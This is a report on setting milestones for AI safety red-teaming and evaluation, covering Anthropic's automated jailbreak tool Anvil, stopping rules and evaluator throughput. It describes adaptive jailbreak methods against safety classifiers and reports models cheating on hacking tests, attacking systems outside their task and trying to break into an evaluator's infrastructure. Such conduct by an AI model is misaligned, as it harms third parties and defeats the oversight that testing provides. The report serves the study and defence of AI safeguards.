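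Testers' access to a system makes a large difference to what they find. Anthropic gave government testers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) direct access to classifier scores, the numbers a filter uses to decide whether to block something. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the scores helped the testers refine their attacks, and that sustained work uncovered more complex weaknesses than single evaluations did. An hour of such testing is worth more than an hour by a bounty participant who sees only a refusal. A milestone based on expert time should therefore specify what the experts can see and how long they have already worked on the system.

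The milestone should also measure time in hours of labour. If each expert has a 1 percent chance of success in any hour, one expert working alone will need 100 hours on average, while ten working at once will need about ten hours by the clock but still about 100 hours of labour. If nobody succeeds, the hours spent are a lower limit on the time needed. The two expert teams in the table spent more than 225 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, so the time needed to find one could be 300 hours or 30,000.

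A milestone for automated attackers can count requests instead of hours. Anthropic measured how many requests its automated attacker needed before half of its sessions extracted a substantial amount of a model's hidden reasoning. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figure rose from 2,631 with an early version of the safeguards to 9,003 with the current one. For Fable 5.1, it rose from 1,254 to 3,764. The comparison is useful because the attacker stayed the same, but a stronger attacker next year could lower the figures.

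### Anthropic's red-teaming goal

Anthropic's February 2026 goal of matching or beating its bug bounty avoided most of these units because it compared one group of searchers with another. Such a comparison suits work that has no natural unit. A target of 50 jailbreaks, for example, would become harder to reach each time the company improved its classifiers. If both groups attack the same classifiers with the same questions, they face the same difficulty, so the comparison still makes sense after the classifiers change.

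On 19 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had compared an automated red-teaming system it built with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison covered the bounties' eight questions on three generations of classifiers that Anthropic had used in its products, for a total of 24 pairs of question and classifier. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and tied it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

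On 13 November, 智东西 reported that Anthropic had published its promised blog post with details of the system, which the company calls Anvil. Anvil runs many separate Claude sessions in parallel, and each session adjusts its requests according to the target's responses. According to the post, Anvil's jailbreaks were more severe on average than the human ones even with the same number of requests. This answers the objection to the October announcement that a machine might win simply by trying more often.

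Anthropic also compared the two best universal jailbreak candidates from its latest bounty with three from Anvil. Anvil's were more severe both on average and in the worst case. Together, these results are good evidence that Anvil beat the bounty participants on these questions, but weaker evidence for broader claims.

The 24 pairs are not 24 independent tests. An attack that works on one question may work on others, and each generation of classifiers probably resembles the last. If Anvil and the humans were equally good, each contest would be a coin toss. Anvil would then win all 23 pairs that had a winner about once in 8 million times if those pairs were independent. If only the eight questions were independent, it would win all eight once in 256 times. If all the questions shared a single weakness and only the three generations were independent, it would win all three once in eight times.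 The result is much less surprising than "23 of 24" suggests, but chance is still an unlikely explanation unless the questions were nearly identical.

The human baseline may also have been weak. The bounty that took 430 hours produced no jailbreaks for four of its eight questions. If it was one of the bounties in the comparison, as the eight questions suggest, Anvil could win on those four by finding any jailbreak against that bounty's classifiers. The earlier bounty with ten forbidden questions had attracted more than 3,000 hours of work. The February goal did not say how many people or hours the baseline had to include, so a bounty with low participation would have made the goal easier to meet.

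The speed comparison similarly favours Anvil, because its sessions run in parallel, day and night, while bounty participants work when they have time. A cost comparison would require the price of Anvil's computing and the human participants' wages or prizes.

Anvil's lead also depends on what Anthropic counts. The company had Claude sort the strategies in samples of both sides' attack records into 54 kinds. The humans used 48 of these kinds and Anvil used 36; both used 30. Anvil did better on severity. Its average score was higher on 21 of the 30 shared kinds, and the median score was 0.65 for the six kinds that only Anvil used, against 0.38 for the 18 that only the humans used.

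Anthropic judged that Anvil's findings were "more substantial in aggregate", which was its test. Someone who cared most about severity would agree, but the same results could count as falling short of the milestone if breadth mattered most. The counts are rough because they rely on samples and one AI model's sorting. Still, if Anthropic ended its bounties because Anvil had outperformed them, it could miss the 18 kinds that only humans used, a third of the total.

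The goal concerned classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, but the announced comparison covered only biological weapons. Anvil also defeated the safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model in the cybersecurity test, with first successes after half an hour to three and a half hours. That result does not show how well it would do on chemical weapons, where the questions and the classifiers' weaknesses may differ.

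Anthropic graded its own result and has now described the method, but outsiders cannot repeat the comparison without the same classifiers and a Claude model with its own safeguards turned off. When Anthropic left those safeguards on, they blocked 97 percent of Anvil's sessions, 85 percent of them at the first request. An independent evaluator with full access could repeat the test on a few new questions in days, if Anvil is as fast as the company reports.

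Anvil's results may partly reflect general progress in AI, since Anthropic found that it usually succeeds more often when a stronger Claude model runs it. A red-teaming milestone of this kind can therefore become easier to meet as models improve, as can some safety benchmarks. The tool is still just as useful, because attackers will have stronger models too. But the company should repeat the comparison with each new generation of models, because a tool that beat humans in 2026 may not match attackers using the models available in 2028.

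The milestone measured how well the red team performed, not how well the safeguards worked. Anvil met it by finding severe jailbreaks in classifiers that Anthropic had used in its products, so a better red-team result was a sign of weaker classifiers. The safeguards improve only when someone fixes the flaws the red team finds.

### How long to test without a success

A team that finds nothing has to decide when to stop. The "rule of three" gives a quick answer. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and that the attempts are independent. The chance of no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5 percent:

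(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean attempts, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is at most 1 percent. To lower the limit to 1 in 1,000, the tester needs 3,000 clean attempts. The limit is about 4.7/*n* after one success and about 6.3/*n* after two.

A limit of 1 percent offers less protection than it seems to, because at that rate an attacker who makes 69 independent attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once. The team should first estimate how many attempts a real attacker could make, and then choose a limit low enough to protect against that many.

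The team must also count every attempt since the system last changed. If the true success rate is 1 percent, a batch of 300 attempts has about a 5 percent chance of containing no successes. A team that runs 20 such batches has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one with no successes, and reporting only that batch would be misleading.

The rule's weak point is its assumption that attempts are independent. When they aren't, the number of attempts can make a test look far more thorough than it was. Suppose ten testers make 30 attempts each, but each tester only tries variations on one idea. If each tester's variations succeed or fail together, the test contains ten independent attempts, not 300, and the 95 percent limit is 26 percent instead of 1 percent.

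Two of the tests in the table show that a result of no successes does not rule out successes in a later test. None of the 183 people in the earlier bounty found a universal jailbreak. If we treat each person as one attempt, the rule gives an upper limit of 1.6 percent on the success rate per person. At that rate, 339 new participants of the same ability would produce five or six successes. In the public challenge, one team found a universal jailbreak and another found one that HackerOne calls borderline. This result was compatible with the earlier one, though the comparison is loose because the two events had different tasks and possibly different classifiers.

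### How long to keep looking for new kinds

A team that does find jailbreaks needs a different stopping rule, because it wants to know whether more searching would turn up anything new. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, helps with this. It puts the chance that the next valid finding is of a new kind at

(number of findings whose kind has appeared exactly once) / (total number of findings)

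Suppose a team has 400 valid findings, and 12 of them are the only example of their kind. The estimated chance that the next valid finding will be of a new kind is 12/400, or 3 percent, so the team would expect to check about 33 more valid findings to see one. If the team had the same 12 single examples among only 40 findings, the estimate would be 30 percent, and it would be much too early to stop.

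This works because each of the 400 findings can be set aside in turn and treated as the next one. In exactly 12 cases, its kind does not appear among the other 399. The estimate assumes the next finding will come from the same process as the earlier ones.

The calculation depends on duplicate reports, but many bounties discourage them by paying only the first person to report a flaw. If testers don't report duplicates, nearly every kind of flaw will appear only once, and the search will look as if it has barely begun. If testers copy one another, the extra duplicates will make the search look more complete than it is. A team that wants to use the rule should ask for duplicates, perhaps for a small payment, and keep testers from sharing findings until they have reported them.

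The estimate also does not account for severity. A 3 percent chance of a new kind may be acceptable if new kinds are likely to be minor, but not if one of them could disable every safeguard.

### How adaptive attackers break both rules

An adaptive attacker learns from each failure and changes the next attempt, so the chance of success rises over time. A long run of early failures therefore does not put an upper limit on the later success rate. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* found that adaptive attacks accounted for most of the models' remaining weaknesses, while the safeguards stopped nearly all attacks that used a fixed disguise. The rule of three best fits these fixed attacks, which matter least.

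Anthropic's test of hidden reasoning illustrates how large the error can be. The human experts made about 102,200 requests before their first substantial success. Just before it, the rule of three would have put the success rate at no more than about 1 in 34,000. Anvil needed only 435 requests to succeed. If the same limit had applied to Anvil, its chance of succeeding within that many requests would have been only about 1.3 percent. The clean run had measured how hard the system was for those experts using their methods, and Anvil used different methods.

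Fixed tests can exaggerate progress for the same reason. When Anthropic replayed recorded attacks against several versions of its safeguards for hidden reasoning, the share that succeeded fell from 31.5 percent to 0.4 percent, a factor of nearly 80. Anvil, which could adapt, needed only about three times as many requests as before. In real traffic, the success rate of attempts to extract the reasoning fell from 18.6 to 8.1 percent on Claude Opus 5 and from 33.8 percent to zero on Fable 5.1. These figures measure different things, and Anthropic notes that it improved other protections during the same period. But a team that reported only the replayed attacks would have claimed a much larger improvement than an adaptive attacker would notice.

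New attackers also make the Good–Turing estimate unreliable. Testers who have run out of ideas will keep reporting the same kinds of failure, so the estimate will fall towards zero even if other people would find something new at once. For example, a long bounty with human testers alone might never have found Anvil's six kinds.

A team can reduce these errors by counting campaigns instead of attempts. A campaign is everything that one tester, or one automated session, does from a fresh start until it succeeds or uses up a fixed budget. Learning within a campaign then doesn't invalidate the calculation, because the whole campaign counts as one trial. Campaigns by the same person or the same AI model still resemble each other, so the team should use several kinds of attacker and report the results for each. Even then, the limit applies only to attackers who are similar to those tested and have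 the same budget.

### A model milestone

Several details of the text below come from problems that have already occurred. The scope lists every place where the safeguard should run because even a strong classifier gives no protection where it is turned off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's biological classifiers did not run on those chats from May 2025 to April 2026.

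The repair times are the ones Anthropic will set for other companies' software from January 2027. Companies will have 30 days to repair serious flaws and 45 days to repair the rest before Anthropic publishes the details, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Google's security team Project Zero disagrees with varying the deadline by severity, since severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. A repair deadline also keeps a team from piling up findings that nobody deals with. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that an AI search flagged 6,202 serious flaws in widely used software, and that some developers asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly because they could not keep up.

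The retest includes harmless requests because a filter can stop more attacks just by blocking more of everything. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that a new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

The numbers are illustrative, and a team should adjust them to the harm and to its budget.

1. Scope: By 30 June 2027, the red team will complete a test of the biological weapons classifiers on model M. An annex lists every product and internal tool that uses the model, and any place where the company runs it without the classifiers.
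2. Baseline: Before the test, the company will hold a bounty with at least 100 qualified testers, 2,000 hours of work and 20 questions. The red team will attack the same questions and the same classifier versions with the same access. It will also attack ten new questions that an outside evaluator keeps secret until the test begins.
3. Effort floor: The red team will spend at least 500 hours of expert labour, using at least eight people who work separately, and will run at least 300 automated campaigns of 5,000 requests each.
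4. Severity scale: Level 1 is harmful text of no practical use. Level 2 gives some practical help that is easy to find elsewhere. Level 3 gives significant help with one question. Level 4 does so across most questions. Outside experts will grade all findings without knowing who or what produced them.
5. Success: The red team meets the goal if its best finding is at least as severe as the best bounty finding on 16 of the 20 shared questions, and if it finds at least 80 percent of the kinds of failure that the bounty found. (Anvil, with 30 of the humans' 48 kinds, would have met the first condition on Anthropic's figures and failed the second.)
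6. Repair and retest: The company will repair findings at levels 3 and 4 within 30 days and all others within 45. The red team will then replay the successful attacks, spend 100 new hours attacking the repaired system, and measure how many harmless requests the classifiers block.
7. Stopping rule: Testing may stop when the team has met the effort floor, when 300 campaigns in a row since the last repair have produced nothing at level 3 or 4, and when the Good–Turing estimate for new kinds is below 5 percent. The report will give these figures separately for human and automated attackers, and will state that they do not apply to attackers with better tools or larger budgets.

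## Setting a milestone for evaluation throughput

Developers release new models faster than a small team can test them thoroughly, so an organisation may want a target for evaluation throughput. The field has no agreed unit for this. Outside evaluators work without a uniform set of rules, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), so a team has to define its own unit before it sets a number.

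### What counts as one completed evaluation

A team completes one evaluation when it has tested one named version of a model in every domain on an agreed list, spent at least a stated amount of effort, checked the quality of the results, and written down a finding.

The version matters because developers often give testers several checkpoints (saved states of a model still in development), and a result for one checkpoint may not hold for the next. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, reports that the biosecurity group SecureBio assessed two checkpoints of GPT-5.5.

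A domain is an area of possible harm, such as biology or hacking. Without an agreed list of domains, a team running late can drop its slowest one and still report the evaluation as finished.

This effort is mostly elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do by giving it better tools, more attempts or more computing power. Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. In July 2026 AISI, the British government's testing institute, warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). Two teams can run the same tasks on the same model with different budgets and reach different conclusions, so the record should include the budget.

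Quality checks catch misleading results. AISI gave hacking tasks to five models and found that all five tried to cheat, for instance by searching online for solutions or attacking systems outside the test. The share of runs with cheating ranged from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A tester who looked only at final answers could mistake some of these runs for skill. The researcher Sayash Kapoor points out in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that an AI agent can also book the right flight but make a huge mistake in the process, which only someone who reads all its steps will notice.

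A finished evaluation needs a written conclusion as well as scores. The written finding should also give the team's confidence in that conclusion and the conditions it applies to. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test.

Looser definitions can make the same work look much larger. Suppose a team spends six weeks testing one model in three domains, with four tests in each. Before that, it runs all the tests quickly on an earlier checkpoint.

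| What the team counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Completed evaluations, as defined above | 1 |
| Model versions tested | 2 |
| Combinations of version and domain | 6 |
| Test runs | 24 |

All four totals are accurate. A team with a target of 24 "evaluations" a year could reach it in six weeks by choosing the last one.

Counts of "models tested" can grow with just as little effort. Scale AI ran a new chemistry benchmark of 600 questions on roughly 30 frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. AISI took about two years to test a similar number of models. The benchmark may be excellent, but a team whose list also includes biology and hacking would not have completed a single evaluation after all 30 runs.

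### What public bodies and evaluators have completed

Three bodies have published figures, each in a different unit.

| Body | Published figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | More than 30 models | November 2023 to October 2025 |
| CAISI, its US counterpart | More than 40 evaluations | Up to 5 May 2026 |
| METR, a nonprofit evaluator | 9 reports | 2025 |
| METR | 2 reports | 1 January to 20 November 2026 |

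*Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament on 28 October 2025, gives AISI's figure of "over 30" models, or about 1.3 a month. AISI's director gave the same figure, "more than 30", that December in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), and the minister repeated it on 28 April 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026). At its earlier pace, AISI would have tested about eight more models between the two parliamentary answers. "Over 30" would still have been true, but it would also have been true if testing had stopped. A running total with a vague lower limit therefore cannot show whether a team is on schedule.

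NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI's figure includes tests of unreleased models, but it does not define an evaluation. The table does not show that CAISI does more than AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. If AISI tested each of its 30 models in three domains and counted each pairing of model and domain as one evaluation, it could report 90 evaluations.

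METR lists its reports with dates, so its pace is easier to follow. Its nine reports from 2025 covered at least 12 models, and it wrote six of the reports in partnership with the developer, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The number of reports fell to two in 2026, but METR also carried out two longer exercises that year on the risks from AI companies' internal use of their models. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) drew on information from the companies, six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. A target for the number of reports would have discouraged these longer exercises.

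Published reports are an even worse guide to CAISI's output, because counting them would have given a throughput of zero while testing continued. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, government officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments, although it continued to test models internally.

Evaluators often have little time for each test. METR had three weeks for GPT-5 in 2025, from receiving the first checkpoint on 10 July to giving preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. miclchen reports that METR had two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and that SecureBio spent eight days on GPT-5.5. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says that a US executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to certain models for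 up to 30 days before they first go to selected partners.

Evaluators also get different kinds of access. NIST states that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure what a model can do without first having to get past those safeguards. METR takes no payment, but companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free.

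Evaluators can lose access to models for reasons beyond their control. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that AISI would not be able to test new models from the two companies. AISI also wrote that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The following month, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express) reported the British AI minister's statement that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A team that depends on voluntary access should report how many models it could test, how many of those it finished testing, and which ones developers withheld, so that readers don't mistake a developer's refusal for slow work by the evaluator.

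None of the three bodies gives a target alongside these figures. The US government may have set one in its framework for testing frontier models, but the framework is confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials later declined to hand over key documents about it despite a legal agreement with a nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. So there is no public record of how a throughput target affects an evaluation body, and a team that sets one has to start from its own capacity.

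### How much a team can do

Ten staff who each work 46 weeks a year provide 460 staff-weeks. That allows about 19 staff-weeks per evaluation if they complete 24 evaluations, or about 13 if they complete 36.

The loss of depth is worse than those averages suggest, because for every model the team has to arrange access, set up the computers, run the standard tests and write the report. The next table assumes that these tasks take eight staff-weeks per evaluation and that the remaining time goes to deeper investigation.

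| Evaluations a year | Staff-weeks for each | Of which investigation | Investigation in the whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 29 | 21 | 332 |
| 24 | 19 | 11 | 268 |
| 36 | 13 | 5 | 172 |
| 48 | 10 | 2 | 76 |

Moving from 24 evaluations to 36 raises the count by half but cuts the time for investigating each model by more than half. This is the trade-off in the multitask model, with the routine work as the task that managers can count. A team can increase the investigation time in every row of the table by reducing the staff time that routine work takes. If software cut the routine work from eight staff-weeks per evaluation to four, a team doing 36 evaluations would have about nine staff-weeks to investigate each model.

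The number of models to test depends on how many developers release. Between February and September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. That is 11 models in eight months, or about 1.4 a month. Google, Meta and xAI also released models, so a team that wants to cover all five companies could reasonably plan for two a month, though that may be too low if it also tests minor versions.

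Little's law, a result from the study of queues, turns this rate into a workload:

average work in progress = arrival rate × average duration

The law holds because both sides measure the same thing. If 24 models a year each take six weeks, testing occupies 24 × 6 = 144 model-weeks. Spread over 52 weeks, that averages about 2.8 models under way at any time. The order and size of the individual jobs do not matter, as long as, over the long run, the team finishes work about as fast as it arrives.

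A team that can handle only two models at once will fall behind. At six weeks each, it finishes one every three weeks on average, or about 17 a year, while 24 arrive. It has three choices:

- Queue. After a year, about seven models are waiting, and a new arrival waits around 20 weeks for its turn. By then its developer has probably released it.
- Narrow. The team takes only 17 of the 24 models, or tests some of them in fewer domains.
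- Shorten. The team cuts the average duration to one month, which brings the work in progress down to two.

The shortest of these durations happens to match the 30 days in the US executive order. To finish 19 staff-weeks of work in 30 days, a team needs between four and five people on each model, so evaluating two models at once would occupy about nine of the ten staff.

Even this plan works only if models arrive at regular intervals, which they don't. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released or announced Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. A team that could evaluate only two models a month would have had to put two of these aside. The team therefore needs capacity that will sit unused in quiet months, although a manager who looks at the yearly count may see it as waste.

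Work can also stop altogether. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations after an incident in which AI agents took action against real people outside their task. Several of its teams then worked on tighter internet controls and live monitoring, and on 1 October 2026 the institute announced that it could resume most evaluation activity (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). If a pause takes five weeks from each of ten staff, the team loses 50 staff-weeks, enough for two or three evaluations. A rigid yearly target would give the team a reason to resume too early.

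### Why the count can rise while information falls

A test teaches the tester most when the result is hard to predict. Information theory gives an exact measure. If the tester expects a model to pass a task with probability *p*, the average information in the result, in bits, is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

| Expected chance of passing | Average information per task |
|---|---|
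| 50% | 1.00 bit |
| 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 98% | 0.14 bits |
| 99.5% | 0.05 bits |

A tester learns about as much from one task that the model has an even chance of passing as from seven tasks that it passes 98 percent of the time. A test is saturated when models pass nearly everything on it. It can still reveal a surprising failure, but it no longer shows which of two strong models is stronger.

Tests reach this point quickly. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed just over 10 percent of apprentice-level hacking tasks in early 2024 and 50 percent on average by late 2025. Such tasks are most informative when models complete half of them, so these will become less informative as models improve further.

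METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. An evaluator with a quota could run the same tasks on five more models, report "at least 16 hours" for each, and add five to its count without learning which model is the most capable.

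Such an evaluator needs harder tasks, which take a long time to make and don't add to this year's count. METR and the research group Epoch AI built one benchmark, MirrorCode, in which agents must recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. METR reports that agents can already complete some tasks of this kind that would take people weeks.

Faulty tasks also reduce what a test can show. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 programming problems. Of the 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4 percent had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole set, and it leaves at most 56 sound problems among the hard ones, which matter most. OpenAI also found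 that models had seen some of the problems during training, and it concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

Someone had to read the failed solutions to find these faults. Testing more models would not have revealed them, since the same broken checks applied to every model. A faulty task can even be dangerous. The Decoder reports that one of AISI's hacking tasks was impossible to solve because of a configuration error, and that a model working on it tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure through an outside service.

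### Automated evaluation and the review bottleneck

Software can now set up a test, run it hundreds of times and score the answers with little human work. AISI gives away tools for this, including Inspect, and governments, companies and academics use them, according to Beaumont. These tools reduce the routine work in an evaluation, but people still have to judge whether the results mean what they appear to mean.

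Reviewing the runs can take longer than the test itself. If a reviewer spent 20 minutes on each of the 475 runs in which AISI tested GPT-5.4, the review would take 158 hours, or about four working weeks. Doubling the number of runs uses some extra computing power but adds another four weeks of reading.

AI systems can do part of the reading, but not reliably enough to do it alone. AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating and treats the resulting figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed cases. Asking the tested models about their rule-breaking did not solve the problem, since they described it as wrong in fewer than half of the cases.

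A team can save time by reading every run that the monitor flags and a random sample of the rest. If a reviewer reads 100 random runs that the monitor passed and finds no cheating, then by the rule of three, cheating probably occurs in less than about 3 percent of such runs. That may be good enough for a general benchmark, but a single missed run can matter a great deal if the question is whether a model ever attacks outside systems.

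A team that automates its tests without adding reviewers will build up a backlog. Suppose the software finishes the runs for four evaluations a month, and the reviewers can check two. After a year, the team has run 48 evaluations and completed 24. The other 24 are waiting for review, and by Little's law a new one will wait about a year. A manager who counted finished runs would report twice the real throughput, so the milestone should count only reviewed evaluations. The next person the team hires should be a reviewer, since faster testing would only lengthen the queue.

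### A balanced target

A single count of evaluations leaves out most of what makes an evaluation useful. Using five other measures together makes it harder for a team to raise that count by lowering its standards.

The first measure is coverage, the share of required domains that the team finished for each model. The milestone should also set a minimum effort, in both expert time and computing power. The team can check whether the computing budget was large enough by repeating some tasks with ten times as much computing power. If the score rises, the team should report the original result as a lower bound.

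The re-test error rate is the share of results that change when different people repeat the test from the written record. Tracking it discourages careless work and incomplete notes. The rate also includes some ordinary randomness, which grows as evaluations become more complex. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that moving from a single model to systems of several agents adds many more sources of variance.

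The time from access to report shows whether results arrive in time to affect a release. Teams should measure it from the day they get working access, since they are not responsible for a developer's delay in providing it.

The share of findings that changed a decision comes closest to an outcome measure. According to Narayan, AISI's findings lead to tangible changes in models before release. Transformer notes that the published safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI also seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the US government blocked it, and to have had little influence on the decision. Its tests may have been as good as AISI's, but officials were free to ignore them, and a throughput target would not have changed that.

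Programmes should publish the share of evaluations that change a decision, but set no target for it. A well-founded finding that a model is safe enough to release may be valuable even if it changes no decision. Evaluators who had to change a set number of decisions would have a reason to exaggerate risks.

### A worked example

An imaginary public institute has ten evaluators and expects 24 new models in 2027. Its required domains are biology, chemistry, hacking and autonomous behaviour. The director first proposes 36 evaluations, to allow for minor versions. That would use all 460 staff-weeks at 13 each and leave nothing for repairing tests, building harder ones or dealing with an incident. The institute adopts this budget instead:

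| Work | Staff-weeks |
|---|---|
| 12 full evaluations at 19 staff-weeks | 228 |
| 12 short screenings at 6 staff-weeks | 72 |
| New, harder tasks and repairs to old ones | 80 |
| 20 re-tests at 1.5 staff-weeks | 30 |
| Reserve for incidents and busy months | 50 |
| Total | 460 |

A screening checks whether a model is clearly more capable than one the institute has already evaluated in full. If it is, the institute uses its reserve to extend the screening into a full evaluation, which takes 13 more staff-weeks. The reserve covers three such cases if nothing else goes wrong.

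The milestone for 31 December 2027 then reads as follows:

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Completed work | 12 full evaluations and 12 screenings, reported separately |
| Coverage | All four domains in every full evaluation |
| Minimum effort | 15 staff-weeks per full evaluation, and a repeat of some tasks in each domain with ten times the computing power |
| Re-test error | No more than 3 of 20 results change |
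| Time from access to report | 30 days or less for at least 10 of the 12 full evaluations |
| Changed decisions | No target; the institute publishes each case |

The re-test limit has to allow for chance, because 20 is a small sample. If 10 percent of the institute's results are unreliable, it will stay within the limit about 87 percent of the time, compared with about 11 percent of the time if 30 percent are unreliable. The test can expose serious carelessness, but it cannot distinguish an error rate of 10 percent from one of 15 percent.

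Little's law shows whether the 30 days are realistic. If the institute does twelve full evaluations a year and each takes 30 days, about one will be under way on average, and the institute has enough people for two. When two overlap, they take nearly the whole staff, so screenings and repairs have to wait. In a month like September 2026, with four important models, the institute could evaluate two in full and would have to screen the others later. It should decide in advance how to choose, for example by prioritising the models whose developers report the largest gains in dangerous abilities.

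If developers offer only eight models for full evaluation, the institute reports eight out of eight and names the models it could not get. It does not add old models or extra checkpoints to bring the total back to 12.

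## Spacing interim targets so that early progress does not hide a late finish

An organisation with a December deadline sets interim targets so that it can check in June whether it is on schedule. These targets can mislead if they count items that take different amounts of work. Suppose the imaginary institute did its 12 short screenings before its 12 full evaluations. After the screenings, it would have finished half of its 24 items but only 24 percent of the work (72 of 300 staff-weeks).

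Front-loading means that more of the counted progress comes early than it would at an even pace. It does no harm by itself, but it misleads anyone who predicts the finish from the early pace. No AI safety programme is known to have published a record long enough to show how often this happens, but governments that had to destroy their chemical weapons left much longer records.

### The chemical weapons schedule

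The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they have, took effect on 29 April 1997. Its longest destruction schedule covered Category 1, the most dangerous weapons, which include nerve agents such as sarin and blister agents such as mustard. The treaty's rules on destruction appear in *Declarations*, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors check the destruction.

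| Deadline for the first members | Total to destroy | Step | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2000 | 1% | 1 point in three years | 0.3 |
| April 2002 | 20% | 19 points in two years | 9.5 |
| April 2004 | 45% | 25 points in two years | 12.5 |
| April 2007 | 100% | 55 points in three years | 18.3 |

An even pace would have required 30 percent by 2000 and 70 percent by 2004. The negotiators chose a slow start partly to allow for "gradual acquisition of experience" and partly to build confidence between states that were giving up weapons together. They set equal yearly steps for the less dangerous categories.

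A state could meet the first three targets and still be on course to finish late. If it kept up the pace of the third step, the last 55 points would take 4.4 years, and it would finish in September 2008, 17 months late. To finish on time, it would have to work almost 50% faster, and meeting the 2004 target was no evidence that it could.

A state that expected to miss an interim target could ask for more time at least 180 days before it. It still had to reach the next target in full and finish by the original date. This rule formally protected the final deadline but left more work for the later stages. The final deadline could also be extended, but only by five years, to April 2012.

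### The United States and Russia

The United States began burning chemical weapons in 1990 on Johnston Atoll, a remote Pacific island. *Three Decades of Chemical Weapons Elimination* (Walker, 2019) attributes the country's success with the first two targets mainly to that early start. The United States needed extensions for the other two. Russia had the largest stockpile, 40,000 tonnes, but little money, and opened its first destruction plant in 2002. Its extensions moved the 20 percent target to April 2007, the 45 percent target to 2009 and the end goal to April 2012, according to DefenceTalk.

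| Share of Category 1 weapons destroyed | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2010 | 83% | 49% |
| End of 2011 | 90% | 60% |
| 29 April 2012, the final deadline | 90% | 62% |
| End of 2012 | 90% | 70% |
| Finished | July 2023 | September 2017 |

The country that was closer to the end goal at the deadline reached it almost six years later.

In April 2012, Russia had about 15,000 tonnes of chemical weapons left to destroy and the United States about 2,850. During 2011, the OPCW had verified the destruction of 4,425 tonnes in Russia and about 1,996 in the United States. At those rates, Russia would have finished in autumn 2015 and the United States in autumn 2013. Russia finished two years later than that and the United States almost ten years later, having spent 11 of its programme's 33 years on the last tenth of its stockpile. The United States destroyed only 8.8 tonnes in 2012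 (OPCW, 2013), because seven of its nine sites had nothing left to destroy and the plants at the other two were not ready.

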